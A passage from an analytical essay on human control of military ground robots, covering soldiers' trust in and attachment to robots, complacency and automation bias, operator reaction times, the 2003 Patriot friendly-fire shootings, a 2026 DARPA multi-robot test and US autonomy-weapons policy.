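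These measures can show whether an operator's trust is calibrated only if someone also records whether the robot was right. Suppose a robot makes 40 reports and four are wrong. One operator rejects the four wrong reports and follows the other 36. Another rejects four at random and probably catches none of the errors. Both agree with the robot 90 per cent of the time, and they might give the same answers on a questionnaire.

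An instructor who knows where the dummies are can tell these two operators apart by counting the errors each one caught. He can then turn on a smoke machine and see whether either one starts checking more often before the robot makes its first mistake.

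## Attachment to the robot and its effect on decisions

An operator trusts a robot when he expects it to work, and is attached to it when he cares what happens to it. Trust and attachment often go together because people grow fond of things that serve them well. But a soldier may rely every day on a robot he would scrap without regret, or be fond of one that breaks down every week.

Trust and attachment also lead to different mistakes. An operator who trusts a robot too much checks it too little, while one who is too attached to it could hold it back from a dangerous job it is there to do in a soldier's place. Someone then has to do the job by hand.

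### Bomb-disposal crews and their robots

For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman, about the robots they used every day. In a questionnaire, she asked them what a robot is, and every answer included the word "tool", "device", "machine" or "mechanical".

Many of them had still named their robots. Brady (Carpenter changed all the names) called his Elly and coaxed her through delicate jobs. Connor's crew often slept in their truck with the robot in the aisle, and named it Danielle so that its youngest member would have a woman to cuddle. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the crew voted on names for later robots, mostly the names of film stars and musicians.

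The names had little to do with whether the robots worked. Jeremy, a team leader, liked robots "a lot" but warned that you can always have problems with them. Aaron had seen robots spin in circles for no reason he could find, and said that if crews felt anything towards them, it was anger and frustration. Rashad was the most detached, saying "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable."

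Carpenter found three kinds of attachment. Some operators treated the robot as a mascot or pet, some treated it as a humanlike companion, and others felt it was part of themselves. One called it an extension of his hands, and another said you could tell who was driving from the way the robot behaved. An operator who feels the robot is part of himself may want to protect it without thinking of it as a friend.

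The interviewees reported that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. Brady answered "yes and no". He would always send the robot before a person, but after four months with one machine he did not want to learn the quirks of another. Wade looked after his robot, Fido, as well as he did his teammates, partly because he knew if something happened to Fido, he would have to walk up to the next bomb himself.

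The University of Washington headline *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* makes the finding sound more alarming than it was, but the interviews can't rule out that attachment affects decisions. The interviewees were volunteers describing their own past choices, and people in their profession pride themselves on putting feelings aside until the job is done. An operator who waited ten seconds too long before sending a robot forward might not know why.

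### What robot users said in a survey

In *Soldier and Robot Interaction in Combat Environments*, Kolb (2012) expected to find that soldiers bond with their robots. He ran an online survey for 18 days in September 2011, mainly through the US Army's web portal. Of the 815 people who opened the link, about 530 had worked with robots and answered the main questions. Most flew drones, but Kolb gives separate figures for the 156 who mainly used ground robots.

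| Answer | All robot users | Ground-robot users |
|---|---|---|
| A robot should be treated as equipment | 64% | 63% |
| Had named their robot | 34% | 42% |
| Had given it a military rank | 6% | 9% |
| Would be "not sorry at all" to lose it in combat | 40% | 42% |
| Would be very or extremely sad to lose it | 11% | 9% |

Another 30 per cent of all users thought a robot should be treated as a member of the team, and most of the rest wrote in some version of "both". In 43 of the 326 free comments, soldiers insisted that robots are only tools. Kolb thinks many of them had guessed what he was looking for and wanted to record their disagreement.

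Ground-robot users would be far less upset by the loss of their robot than by an injury to a teammate. Only 9 per cent would be very sad or devastated if their robot were completely destroyed, compared with 84 per cent if the teammate they liked best were wounded and 54 per cent if the teammate they liked least were wounded.

Naming a robot is weak evidence of attachment. Twenty-six of the robots were named Johnny 5, after a film robot that looks rather like one of the Army's models. Soldiers also name other machines. About half of the ground-robot users had at some time named a car, truck, boat or weapon, slightly more than had named their robot.

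Combat seemed to make users more likely to name or decorate their robots. Of the users who had come under attack more than five times, 45 per cent had named their robot and 14 per cent had given it a medal or badge. Among those who had never used a robot in combat, the figures were 23 and 1 per cent. However, the decorations users chose most often were the Combat Action Badge and the Purple Heart, which a robot used only in training has little chance to earn. Ground robots also made up a larger share of the machines used in combat, and their users were more likely to name them anyway.

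Kolb concluded that soldiers showed "little to no proclivity" to bond with their robots. That overstates his findings a little, since 60 per cent said they would be at least slightly sad to lose theirs. The respondents were also self-selected, and Kolb asked what they would feel, which may differ from what they would do. Still, his result deserves extra weight because it contradicted his own prediction.

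Both studies are well over a decade old, and it is unclear how far they apply to Ukrainian crews, who may drive a cargo robot from many kilometres away or send one full of explosives on a one-way trip. Working at a distance and replacing robots often would probably weaken attachment, though crews might grow more attached to a vehicle that has brought back a wounded friend.

### People who spared the robot

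The best evidence that attachment changes behaviour comes from a computer simulation. The University of South Australia (2019) announced that its professor Mark Billinghurst and researchers from the US Air Force Academy gave people a series of simulated tasks with a robot. The robot was personified, or given humanlike qualities, for only some of the participants.

Participants with the personified robot were 12 per cent less likely to put it at risk of destruction. Instead, they worked harder and took more personal risks. Billinghurst said this extra effort let people who held the robot back achieve about as much overall as those who used it.

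News reports described the participants as soldiers. Defence Connect wrote that "military personnel" begin to treat robots like colleagues, and Australia's Science Channel ran the headline *Troops are putting themselves in harms way to protect robot mates*. The university referred only to "participants" and did not say how many there were. Some may have been cadets, since the Air Force Academy was involved, but this is not stated in the university's announcement or the research paper's abstract. The personal risks were simulated, so no one was in harm's way.

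Wen, Stewart and colleagues (2018) call their results "preliminary" in the abstract of *Band of brothers and bolts*. They also suggest that empathy may affect people's ability to complete a mission, which is hard to reconcile with the university's statement that overall achievement was similar. Perhaps the extra work made up for the missing robot in a short simulation but would not do so over a long day. The experiment shows that making a robot seem more like a person can make people protect it, but is poor evidence of how often soldiers do so.

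The simulation also doesn't directly contradict Carpenter's interviewees. They pictured a choice between a robot and a human life, whereas the people in the simulation could spare the robot by working harder. If attachment affects soldiers' decisions, it is more likely to show in small choices like this, such as walking round a building to look through a window instead of sending the robot in.

### When sparing the robot makes sense

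Soldiers can also have practical reasons for holding a robot back. Kolb recounts a scenario that someone put to him at a 2010 presentation, in which a squad must send either its robot or a careless, unpopular private into a cave full of enemy fighters. A replacement robot would take more than 60 days to arrive, but a replacement soldier would arrive within 24 hours.

Kolb uses the scenario to ask whether feelings for the robot might stop soldiers from sending it into the cave. The long wait for a replacement also matters, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a bomb-disposal team faces one bomb a day, its robot can handle every ordinary one safely, and a soldier who does the job by hand has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed. Over sixty days without a robot, the expected number of deaths would be 60 / 1,000 = 0.06.

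If today's bomb is certain to destroy the robot but has only a 1 per cent chance of killing a soldier, fewer soldiers will die on average if a soldier goes. If the soldier's risk of death is above 6 per cent, the robot should go. With a spare robot in the truck, the unit doesn't have to wait for a replacement, so it has no reason to send a soldier. Brady made a similar point to Carpenter, saying he wouldn't really miss a particular robot because his unit had extra ones.

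If an operator is still reluctant to risk his robot when an identical one is ready to replace it, he is probably attached to it rather than just being prudent. In January 2005 a US Navy bomb-disposal technician in Iraq carried the remains of his robot, Scooby-Doo, into a repair shop in a box. According to Kolb, who takes the story from a press report, the shop offered him a new robot, but he wanted Scooby-Doo back.

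Even he may have had a practical reason, because controls differ slightly from one robot to the next. In Kolb's survey, 69 per cent of users would rather have a damaged robot repaired than replaced, but some said they would take whichever was quicker or cheaper.

Supplying enough robots is therefore the surest way to stop operators from protecting them from risk. Warning a crew about attachment will do little if it has only one robot and must wait two months for a replacement.

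### Tool or teammate

Military writers disagree about whether armies should present robots to soldiers as teammates. Supporters believe this helps soldiers accept and coordinate with the machine. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, argue that autonomous systems will become so important to an army's work that they will in effect be members of the team. They interviewed 17 Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one civilian expert. The interviews are good evidence of what officers think, but they cannot show that a unit performs better when its soldiers call a robot a teammate.

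There is some evidence from civilians that attachment helps performance. *Work with a robot to create a stronger team, a study says* (World Economic Forum, 2019) describes research in which emotional attachment to physical robots led to better performance, much as attachment between human teammates does. The researchers wanted further work with other types of robot. Their subjects also did not have to send the robot to be blown up, when attachment would be most likely to do harm.

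The most relevant military test took place at West Point, the US Army's academy. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe in an essay for the Modern War Institute how researchers gave platoons a four-legged robot called Spot during summer training. The 357 cadets could give it orders in ordinary speech, such as telling it to crouch behind a tree. A researcher was steering Spot, though it seemed to obey on its own.

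At first, most cadets thought of robots more as tools than teammates. Some platoons on a short raid never used the robot, Spot. Others sent it ahead to scout, then up the stairs of buildings, and began to direct it "almost like another person". Platoons on a long approach through thick woodland found Spot noisy and slower than they were, and abandoned it.

The cadets came to see Spot as a teammate where it was useful, without being told to. This suggests that acceptance depends more on good performance than on a friendly introduction. Segars and Rovira think that preparing soldiers to use the robot might build trust sooner, which is plausible, but they did not compare different introductions. The hidden researcher also made Spot better at understanding speech than a real robot might be, so a cadet who expects the next robot to understand him as well could be dangerously mistaken.

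Kolb's survey gives some support to the objection that calling a robot a "teammate" creates false expectations. He asked respondents whether a robot could do the job of their favourite teammate. Among people who had never worked with a robot, 12 per cent said yes, compared with 3 per cent of ground-robot users. Half of the ground-robot users called their machine "not at all intelligent". Newcomers, the people an army would be introducing to robots, therefore seem more likely to expect too much.

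*Cybernetic Models of Existing and Proposed Human-Robot Interaction Structures* draws on work by Groom and Nass to make a related complaint, that designers made the "robot teammate" their goal without properly considering what people need and expect from one. Carpenter's interviews show how much "teammate" can mean to soldiers. In a bomb-disposal team, every member may question the leader's plan, and the others are expected to take criticism without sulking, but Elly could not tell Brady that his plan was wrong.

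None of these studies tested whether describing the same robot to soldiers as a "tool" or a "teammate" changed how often they used it, risked it and caught its errors. Until one does, the cautious choice is for instructors to introduce the robot as equipment and explain what it can and cannot do. They need not forbid soldiers from naming robots, since Carpenter's crews joked about theirs and still knew they were machines. It would be wiser to leave out design features that make a robot seem to suffer, because it doesn't need them for tasks such as carrying water.

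### The operator and the riflemen

In *Relation homme-robot* (2012), a study for the French defence ministry, Coste and Taravella expected robots to progress from "slave" to "partner" after 2020. But most ground robots still need someone to drive them, so the operator matters more to a rifleman as a teammate than the robot does.

De Boisboissel holds that a robot adds nothing to a unit's group spirit and may weaken it. He writes that soldiers under fire tend to bunch together, partly for the comfort of having comrades close. A robot can act as a shield but cannot give that comfort. He also fears that robots would make a disorderly retreat worse, because soldiers may keep running and rely on the machines to protect them.

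De Boisboissel thinks that riflemen's confidence in an operator who shares their danger extends to the robot, and that they may see an operator who is too far back as a separate kind of soldier. He did not measure any of this, but it is plausible. Riflemen cannot judge the software, but they may know from experience whether the operator gives up easily.

De Boisboissel probably goes too far in saying that robots add nothing. *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* (Sebo, Traeger and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which some groups had a robot that made vulnerable statements. At tense moments, people in those groups were more likely to explain their own failures, console a teammate who had made a mistake and laugh together. The participants were not under fire, so the result may not carry over to combat.

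The crews Carpenter studied also laughed together about their robots. After a bomb in Iraq destroyed one, colleagues put up a sign with the operator's name and the words "Why did you kill me?" But these crews lived and worked beside their machines, while riflemen who see a supply robot for five minutes at night have much less to share with its distant driver.

De Boisboissel's remedy is to bring operators and riflemen together outside exercises so that they feel they belong to one unit. The way bomb-disposal teams review their jobs is a more specific model. Jed, a Navy senior chief, told Carpenter that when a team came back from a job, everyone gathered to hear what it had done. Those who had stayed behind asked whether the team could have done something else, and people started joking once everyone understood what had happened.

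An infantry company could do the same after every exercise with robots, with the operator in the room where possible. The riflemen would learn why the robot had stopped at the gate, and the operator would hear what it was like to wait behind it. The company commander could also ask each rifleman who had been driving. If few of them knew, the company would have to fix that itself, because the robot's maker could not.

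### Rehearsing the decision to lose a robot

De Boisboissel writes that soldiers can learn to cope with losing a robot only by training both with it and without it. Deciding to give a robot up is a different skill from carrying on after losing it, and an army can practise the two separately.

Before the exercise, the leader says when it is worth losing the robot, for example to check a doorway that a soldier would otherwise have to enter. The instructor then sets up such a doorway and orders the robot in. An umpire times how long the operator takes to obey. If the robot is "destroyed", the instructor takes it away for the rest of the exercise, so that the crew feels the loss without the army paying for a new machine.

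Each operator should do this exercise once with the robot he has used for months and once with a borrowed one of the same type. If he is consistently slower to send his own, attachment is a likely cause. The instructor should also include a case where the robot is worth more than the task, such as a routine check of an empty shed when no spare robot is available, because operators may otherwise learn to sacrifice robots needlessly.

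Counting decisions would be a much less sensitive test than timing them. Suppose operators normally risk the robot in 50 out of 100 cases. An effect as large as the one in the South Australian simulation would reduce that to 44. Detecting this difference reliably would take roughly a thousand decisions with each kind of robot, which a training school that keeps records could collect but a platoon could not.

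The drill should end with a conversation about the loss. In Grounded Curiosity's *From tool to teammate*, Jacob Choi, an Australian Army staff officer, argues that armies buying fleets of robots must plan for the wellbeing of the soldiers who will lose them. He quotes an operator who remembered intense anger after a blast destroyed his robot, Stacy 4. Jed also described anger, as well as sadness for the "poor little fella" and relief that the bomb had hit the robot instead of his team.

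## Whether a supervising operator is still in control

An operator can trust his robot about the right amount, feel no attachment to it, and still lose control of it. The risk is greatest when he supervises the robot instead of driving it, and it grows while the robot is working well. Two habits cause much of this loss of control. *Complacency* means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, for example by not looking at the camera picture. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice, or relying on its lack of a warning, despite other evidence. An operator with this bias may see a ditch in the camera picture but let the robot drive on because the software has marked no obstacle.

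### How control slips away

If an operator supervises a self-driving load carrier on one 80-minute supply run a day, and the software makes one dangerous steering mistake in every 50 hours of driving, he will encounter a mistake about once in 37 trips. He may therefore work for more than a month without seeing one.

In the first week the operator watches the screen constantly. Nothing goes wrong, so he begins to look elsewhere, which is partly sensible because he must also watch for drones. After a month he glances at the screen only at junctions. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a laboratory experiment that produced this effect. People did two flight simulation tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people caught about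 a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four-fifths. People who had only the engines to watch caught nearly all of them, so the competing tasks mattered as much as the automation.

An operator who looks less often understands the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with five levels of computer help, from none to full automation. When the computer failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood less about what they meant. The carrier's operator may likewise know that the vehicle is on a track beside a wood but not realise that it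 has missed a turning.

The operator therefore notices the mistake late and has to take over in a hurry. He may not know how fast the carrier is moving, which way its wheels point or what is behind it. If he steers hard to avoid one crater, he may drive the carrier into another.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but reduced people's awareness of the situation and worsened their performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from interpreting information to choosing an action. On a scout robot, that would be the step from labelling someone a "possible armed man" to recommending that the operator fire.

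The unit's records would not show the decline, because the carrier arrives every day. The commander sees 37 successful runs and an operator who seems to be getting better at his job. But by the five-part test of control, the operator has already lost the ability to notice errors, and probably the ability to predict what the carrier will do.

### Fading skills and narrowed attention

An operator who seldom drives also loses some of the skill he needs to take over. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

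Ground-robot operators may not follow the same pattern, since many start with a week or two of training, whereas airline pilots have years of flying behind them. If they do follow it, a short driving test every few months would miss the problem, because operators would still remember how to work the controls. In a better refresher, the map would go blank halfway along a route and the operator would have to say where the robot is, which way it is facing and where it could safely turn round.

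Watching the screen more closely can cause the tunnel effect that de Boisboissel warned of. Chen and Joyner (2009) measured something similar in *Concurrent Performance of Gunner's and Robotics Operator's Tasks in a Multitasking Environment*. In a simulated armoured vehicle, people acting as gunners found significantly fewer targets around their own vehicle when they also had to teleoperate a ground robot, manage it, or even just monitor it, the lightest of the three jobs.

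Telling an operator to "pay more attention" therefore does not help much, because he cannot watch the carrier for ditches and search the sky for drones at the same time. Somebody has to assign him one of these tasks and give the other to another soldier.

### A time test

Whether an operator can stop a robot before it does harm depends partly on how much time they have. A robot moving at 3 metres per second will reach a hazard 30 metres away in 10 seconds. In that time, the image must reach the operator, who must notice the hazard, understand it and send a command. The times below are illustrative.

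| | Watching one robot | Watching two robots |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in the picture | 1 s | 1 s |
| Noticing | 3 s | 7 s |
| Understanding | 3 s | 3 s |
| Choosing and sending a command | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 9 s | 13 s |
| Distance the robot covers | 27 m | 39 m |
| Where it receives the command | 3 m before the hazard | 9 m past it |

The second robot adds 4 seconds to the operator's response time because he may be looking at the other picture when the hazard appears. He is then no longer in control of a robot that meets a hazard at this speed and distance, even though he is as skilled as before and his stop button still works. Braking also takes a metre or two, so even an operator with one robot has almost no margin.

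An army can use the same calculation to set limits. With two robots, the operator needs to see hazards at least 39 metres away, or the robots have to slow to 2.3 metres per second. At 15 kilometres an hour (about 4.2 metres per second), the top speed Bidochko gives for Ukrainian carriers, a carrier covers 30 metres in just over 7 seconds. An operator who needs 9 seconds would be too late even with one robot.

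The table also shows how complacency becomes dangerous. Everything except noticing takes 6 seconds, which leaves the operator 4 seconds to notice. If he looks away for longer, he can no longer be sure of stopping the robot. The Lava regiment wanted self-driving partly so that the operator could look away, but on this ground and at this speed he cannot do that and still protect the robot.

Real operators' times will also vary far more than a table of single figures suggests. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control of a self-driving car when nothing urgent was happening, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Most people would respond faster in an emergency, but drivers also have an advantage over remote operators because they sit in the car and can see the whole road ahead. A unit should therefore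 time its own operators, with their normal radio delay, and plan for the slow attempts. If an operator has 10 seconds to take control, and averages 9 but takes more than 10 on a quarter of attempts, he will fail a quarter of the time.

### Following a machine after it fails

Enough time does not help an operator who sees evidence that the machine is unreliable but follows it anyway. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot guided each of 26 people to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly. Minutes later, the experimenters filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot's directions to an exit, including those who had just seen it fail. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by the door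 they had come in through.

Although this result seems to conflict with the experiments in which one failure sharply reduced trust, those experiments measured trust mainly in calm conditions. A person in smoke may follow a guide he doubts because he has no time to think of anything better. Some participants may also have suspected that the fire was not real and so seen no harm in following the robot. The study still gives reason not to assume that a soldier who has seen a robot go wrong will overrule it under pressure.

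Knowing more about artificial intelligence may help, though possibly only after an early stage of over-reliance. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, then could change their answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more.

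If soldiers follow the same curve, a short course could move them from healthy suspicion to too much confidence. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it compared different people rather than following the same people through training. Its participants were also members of the public, who had no comrades in the aircraft and were not under fire. An army could test this cheaply by giving recruits the same kind of task before a robotics course, straight after it and six months later.

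There are still few experiments with serving soldiers who supervise ground robots, and recent laboratory work does not make up for the shortage. In a 2025 study by Rindfuss and colleagues, 12 participants, most of whom had studied engineering or science, checked a simulated system's reports of troop movements in satellite data. The system gave two reports every 30 seconds and was right 84 per cent of the time in some sessions and 67 per cent in others, so even the more accurate version made a mistake about every minute and a half.

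Such frequent errors make sense in an experiment on how trust rises and falls, because the researchers need many changes to measure. But operators have little chance to grow complacent with a machine that is wrong every 90 seconds. The carrier that goes wrong once in 37 trips is the dangerous case, and testing it would take weeks with each operator. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026), an essay from Canada's defence research agency, recommends recording when people intervene and how well they recover after a system error, as well as how much they say they trust the system. The essay is about fighter pilots and contains no new data, but its measures would suit ground-robot operators equally well.

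### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The consequences are clearest in a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot's radar tracks whatever is flying nearby, and its computer classifies each track as an aircraft or a type of missile. In one mode the crew must order each shot, but in automatic mode the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless somebody stops it.

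On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and therefore as a threat to the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry identified several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered weapons from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment, which answers a radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly, had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the battery contacted its battalion headquarters by radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

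The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the board, they had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat, with little on Iraq in particular or on false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

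A day later, an American F-16 pilot thought a radar on the ground was targeting him and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

The second fatal shooting came on 2 April, after the Army had tightened its procedures. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot batteries now kept their launchers on standby so they could not fire even if the computer was in automatic mode. A false track then appeared that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare for a shot. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

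That officer exercised his authority over the weapon but could not predict, as the five-part test requires, what the system would do in response to his order. The new procedure added a human step but did not ensure that the person performing it understood it.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, explained why the Patriot was likely to make some mistakes in Iraq even if they were rare. Its designers had expected heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, about 60 batteries were deployed while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so the system had very many chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. The task force found that the system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement.

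John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, examined the human side at the request of the Army's air-defence leaders. He had worked on the Patriot for much of his career. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) and earlier reports, he describes two connected failures. The Army had trusted the automation too much, although prewar tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks. It had also trained crews in routine drills, with little practice in judging unclear situations. Hawley argues that a crew that has learned only the drill adds so little judgement that the system is in practice fully automatic.

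He wanted crews to train more like experts, by practicing on ambiguous tracks and having time to learn why the computer classifies things as it does. The Army changed its equipment, procedures and some of its training, but 14 years later Hawley still saw the crews' training and experience as a weak point. Retraining is a reasonable remedy, but no published test seems to show that retrained crews catch more of the system's mistakes. The lack of later shootings on the same scale would be little evidence that it works, since Patriots have rarely operated under such crowded skies.

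The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, six times as long as the 10 seconds in the time test, but that was not enough. The crew had little to check the computer against because they had no wider picture of the airspace and no answer from the aircraft. A ground-robot operator who sees only the robot's camera picture, already labeled by the software, is in much the same position. More time would help him only if he could use it to get a second source, such as a drone overhead or a radio call to the nearest squad.

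### One operator and four vehicles at Fort Knox

In a test on 15 October 2026, DARPA tried to leave the decision to fire to humans and almost everything else to the machines. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes four experimental vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky. One used satellite images to drive up a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two of the others moved forward to support it, and a simulated rocket then struck a target about 300 yards (275 metres) away.

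One operator supervised all four robots. According to 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the operator received satellite images of the simulated threat and sent the team to investigate. The lead vehicle also carried a drone that could inspect a target or attack it. DARPA's Jason Gregory said the robots did all the moving and detecting themselves but would not fire until a human gave the command. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes the rule that the operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

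The operator was therefore on the loop for driving and in the loop for firing. The design deals sensibly with the time test, because the lead vehicle stopped when it found something and waited for instructions, so the operator did not have to intervene while it was moving. The vehicles also moved in stages, so for part of the trial he had only one moving robot to watch, and the ratio of one operator to four vehicles is less impressive than it looks.

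The test is much weaker evidence about the quality of the operator's decision. Neither account reports how long he had, how many detections were false or whether he rejected any. He could review what the vehicles had found, but nothing similar would have prompted him to look for what they had missed. If every detection in a demonstration is a real target, every approval will be correct even if the operator never looks at the picture.

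DARPA's next trials, planned for December 2026, are meant to collect soldiers' feedback. A harder trial would put harmless lookalikes among the targets, such as a farm truck under a camouflage net, along with one real target that the software tends to miss. Counting how many of the software's wrong detections each soldier refused would be more informative than asking soldiers whether they felt in control.

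### What the rules ask of operators

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, the weapon can choose and attack targets without further human input. The robots at Fort Knox would probably count as semi-autonomous, because a person decided whether to attack each target.

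The directive covers weapons, so it does not apply to the load carriers and evacuation vehicles that do most of the work at the front. Nobody has to show that the operator of a stretcher robot can stop it in time, even though the passenger's safety may depend on that.

Where the directive does apply, it places duties on designers, armed services and soldiers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended must end it or request more operator input. The armed services must set up training and review it periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Barnes and colleagues quote the directive's first edition, from 2012, which requires the operator's screen to be easy for trained operators to understand and to give them traceable feedback on the system's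 status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

The directive does not set how many robots one operator may supervise, how many seconds the operator must have, or how many errors the operator must catch in training. Its drafters had good reason to leave these numbers open, since a sentry gun and a missile battery need different limits. But a unit could meet the directive's wording with either a slideshow or a demanding six-month course.

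Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive has no such general requirement, and it defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can act without an operator in the loop. The same official said that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. Holding the operator responsible is reasonable as long as he could have known about the error and stopped it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent.

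The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, applies more widely, to military uses of AI in general. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits well enough to judge their use in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. States should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

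The declaration's wording on automation bias sets a demanding goal for training, which in the Berlin experiments protected people only against the kind of error they had practised. The goal to "reduce the risk" is still achievable, but a state that relies on a course alone would be using the remedy with the weakest record.

American policy is also changing. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research centre, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but a replacement does not seem to have been published. The memorandum also calls for controllability, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. This is close to the third and fourth parts of the test of control, and is harder to satisfy with paperwork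 than a requirement for "appropriate" judgement.

Reactions to the order differed. Michael Horowitz, one of the two researchers behind the nine-country experiment, had helped write the earlier policy. He told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change, and that updating the directive as technology developed made sense. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy would manipulate autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or harm civilians. An enemy who learns what makes the software detect a target can produce false detections at will, and operators who have seen the software work correctly for months will be the easiest to deceive.

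Congress may put part of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. A law would be harder to withdraw than a directive, but this one would repeat the undefined word "appropriate".

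Units may have to write their own detailed procedures for human control. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, compares three ways Australia's partners word their policies on human control, then offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine has not yet provided them. For a ground-robot platoon, such a procedure could be just a table of maximum speeds and robots per operator for open road, woodland and streets with friendly troops.

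Training alone is not enough to meet these rules. It can teach operators what the system is likely to get wrong, and practice may take a second or two off the time they need to understand a hazard, but it cannot reduce the delay in the robot's video or let them look at two screens at once. The outcome depends more on the commander who sets the speed and number of robots, and on the engineer who designs the screen, than on the instructor.

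### Fewer robots per operator

Giving each operator one robot instead of two has the most predictable effect. It saves 4 seconds in the time test, enough to change the result from a fail to a narrow pass. Like the span-of-control formula, the test suggests that the right number of robots per operator depends on the task. One operator could reasonably supervise four stationary sentry robots, but only one robot driving past friendly soldiers.

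A rule of one robot per operator would require more people. CSIS counts three to six people for a single Ukrainian or Russian attack-drone mission, including a pilot for each aircraft, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Armies want autonomy largely to reduce such numbers, so the rule would remove much of the reason to buy it. Midwood also notes that too little work can make people less engaged. An operator with a single robot on an easy road may get bored and look away, which would lose him the 4 seconds he had gained.

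### Displays that show what the robot intends

A better screen can let the operator correct the robot's plan before the robot carries it out. If the screen shows the planned path for the next 60 metres and the robot moves at 3 metres per second, an operator who spots a bad turn at the far end has 20 seconds to intervene. That is enough time even with two robots, when he needs 13 seconds.

The display should stay simple. Barnes and colleagues describe experiments in which people supervised a convoy with a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats around their own vehicle. Software suggested route changes. Brief written reasons for each suggestion made people less likely to follow bad advice, but unnecessary information worsened their performance. Midwood suggests showing a recommendation, the reason for it, how confident the system is and what it will do next. The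 system's confidence and its next action would have been the most useful to a Patriot crew.

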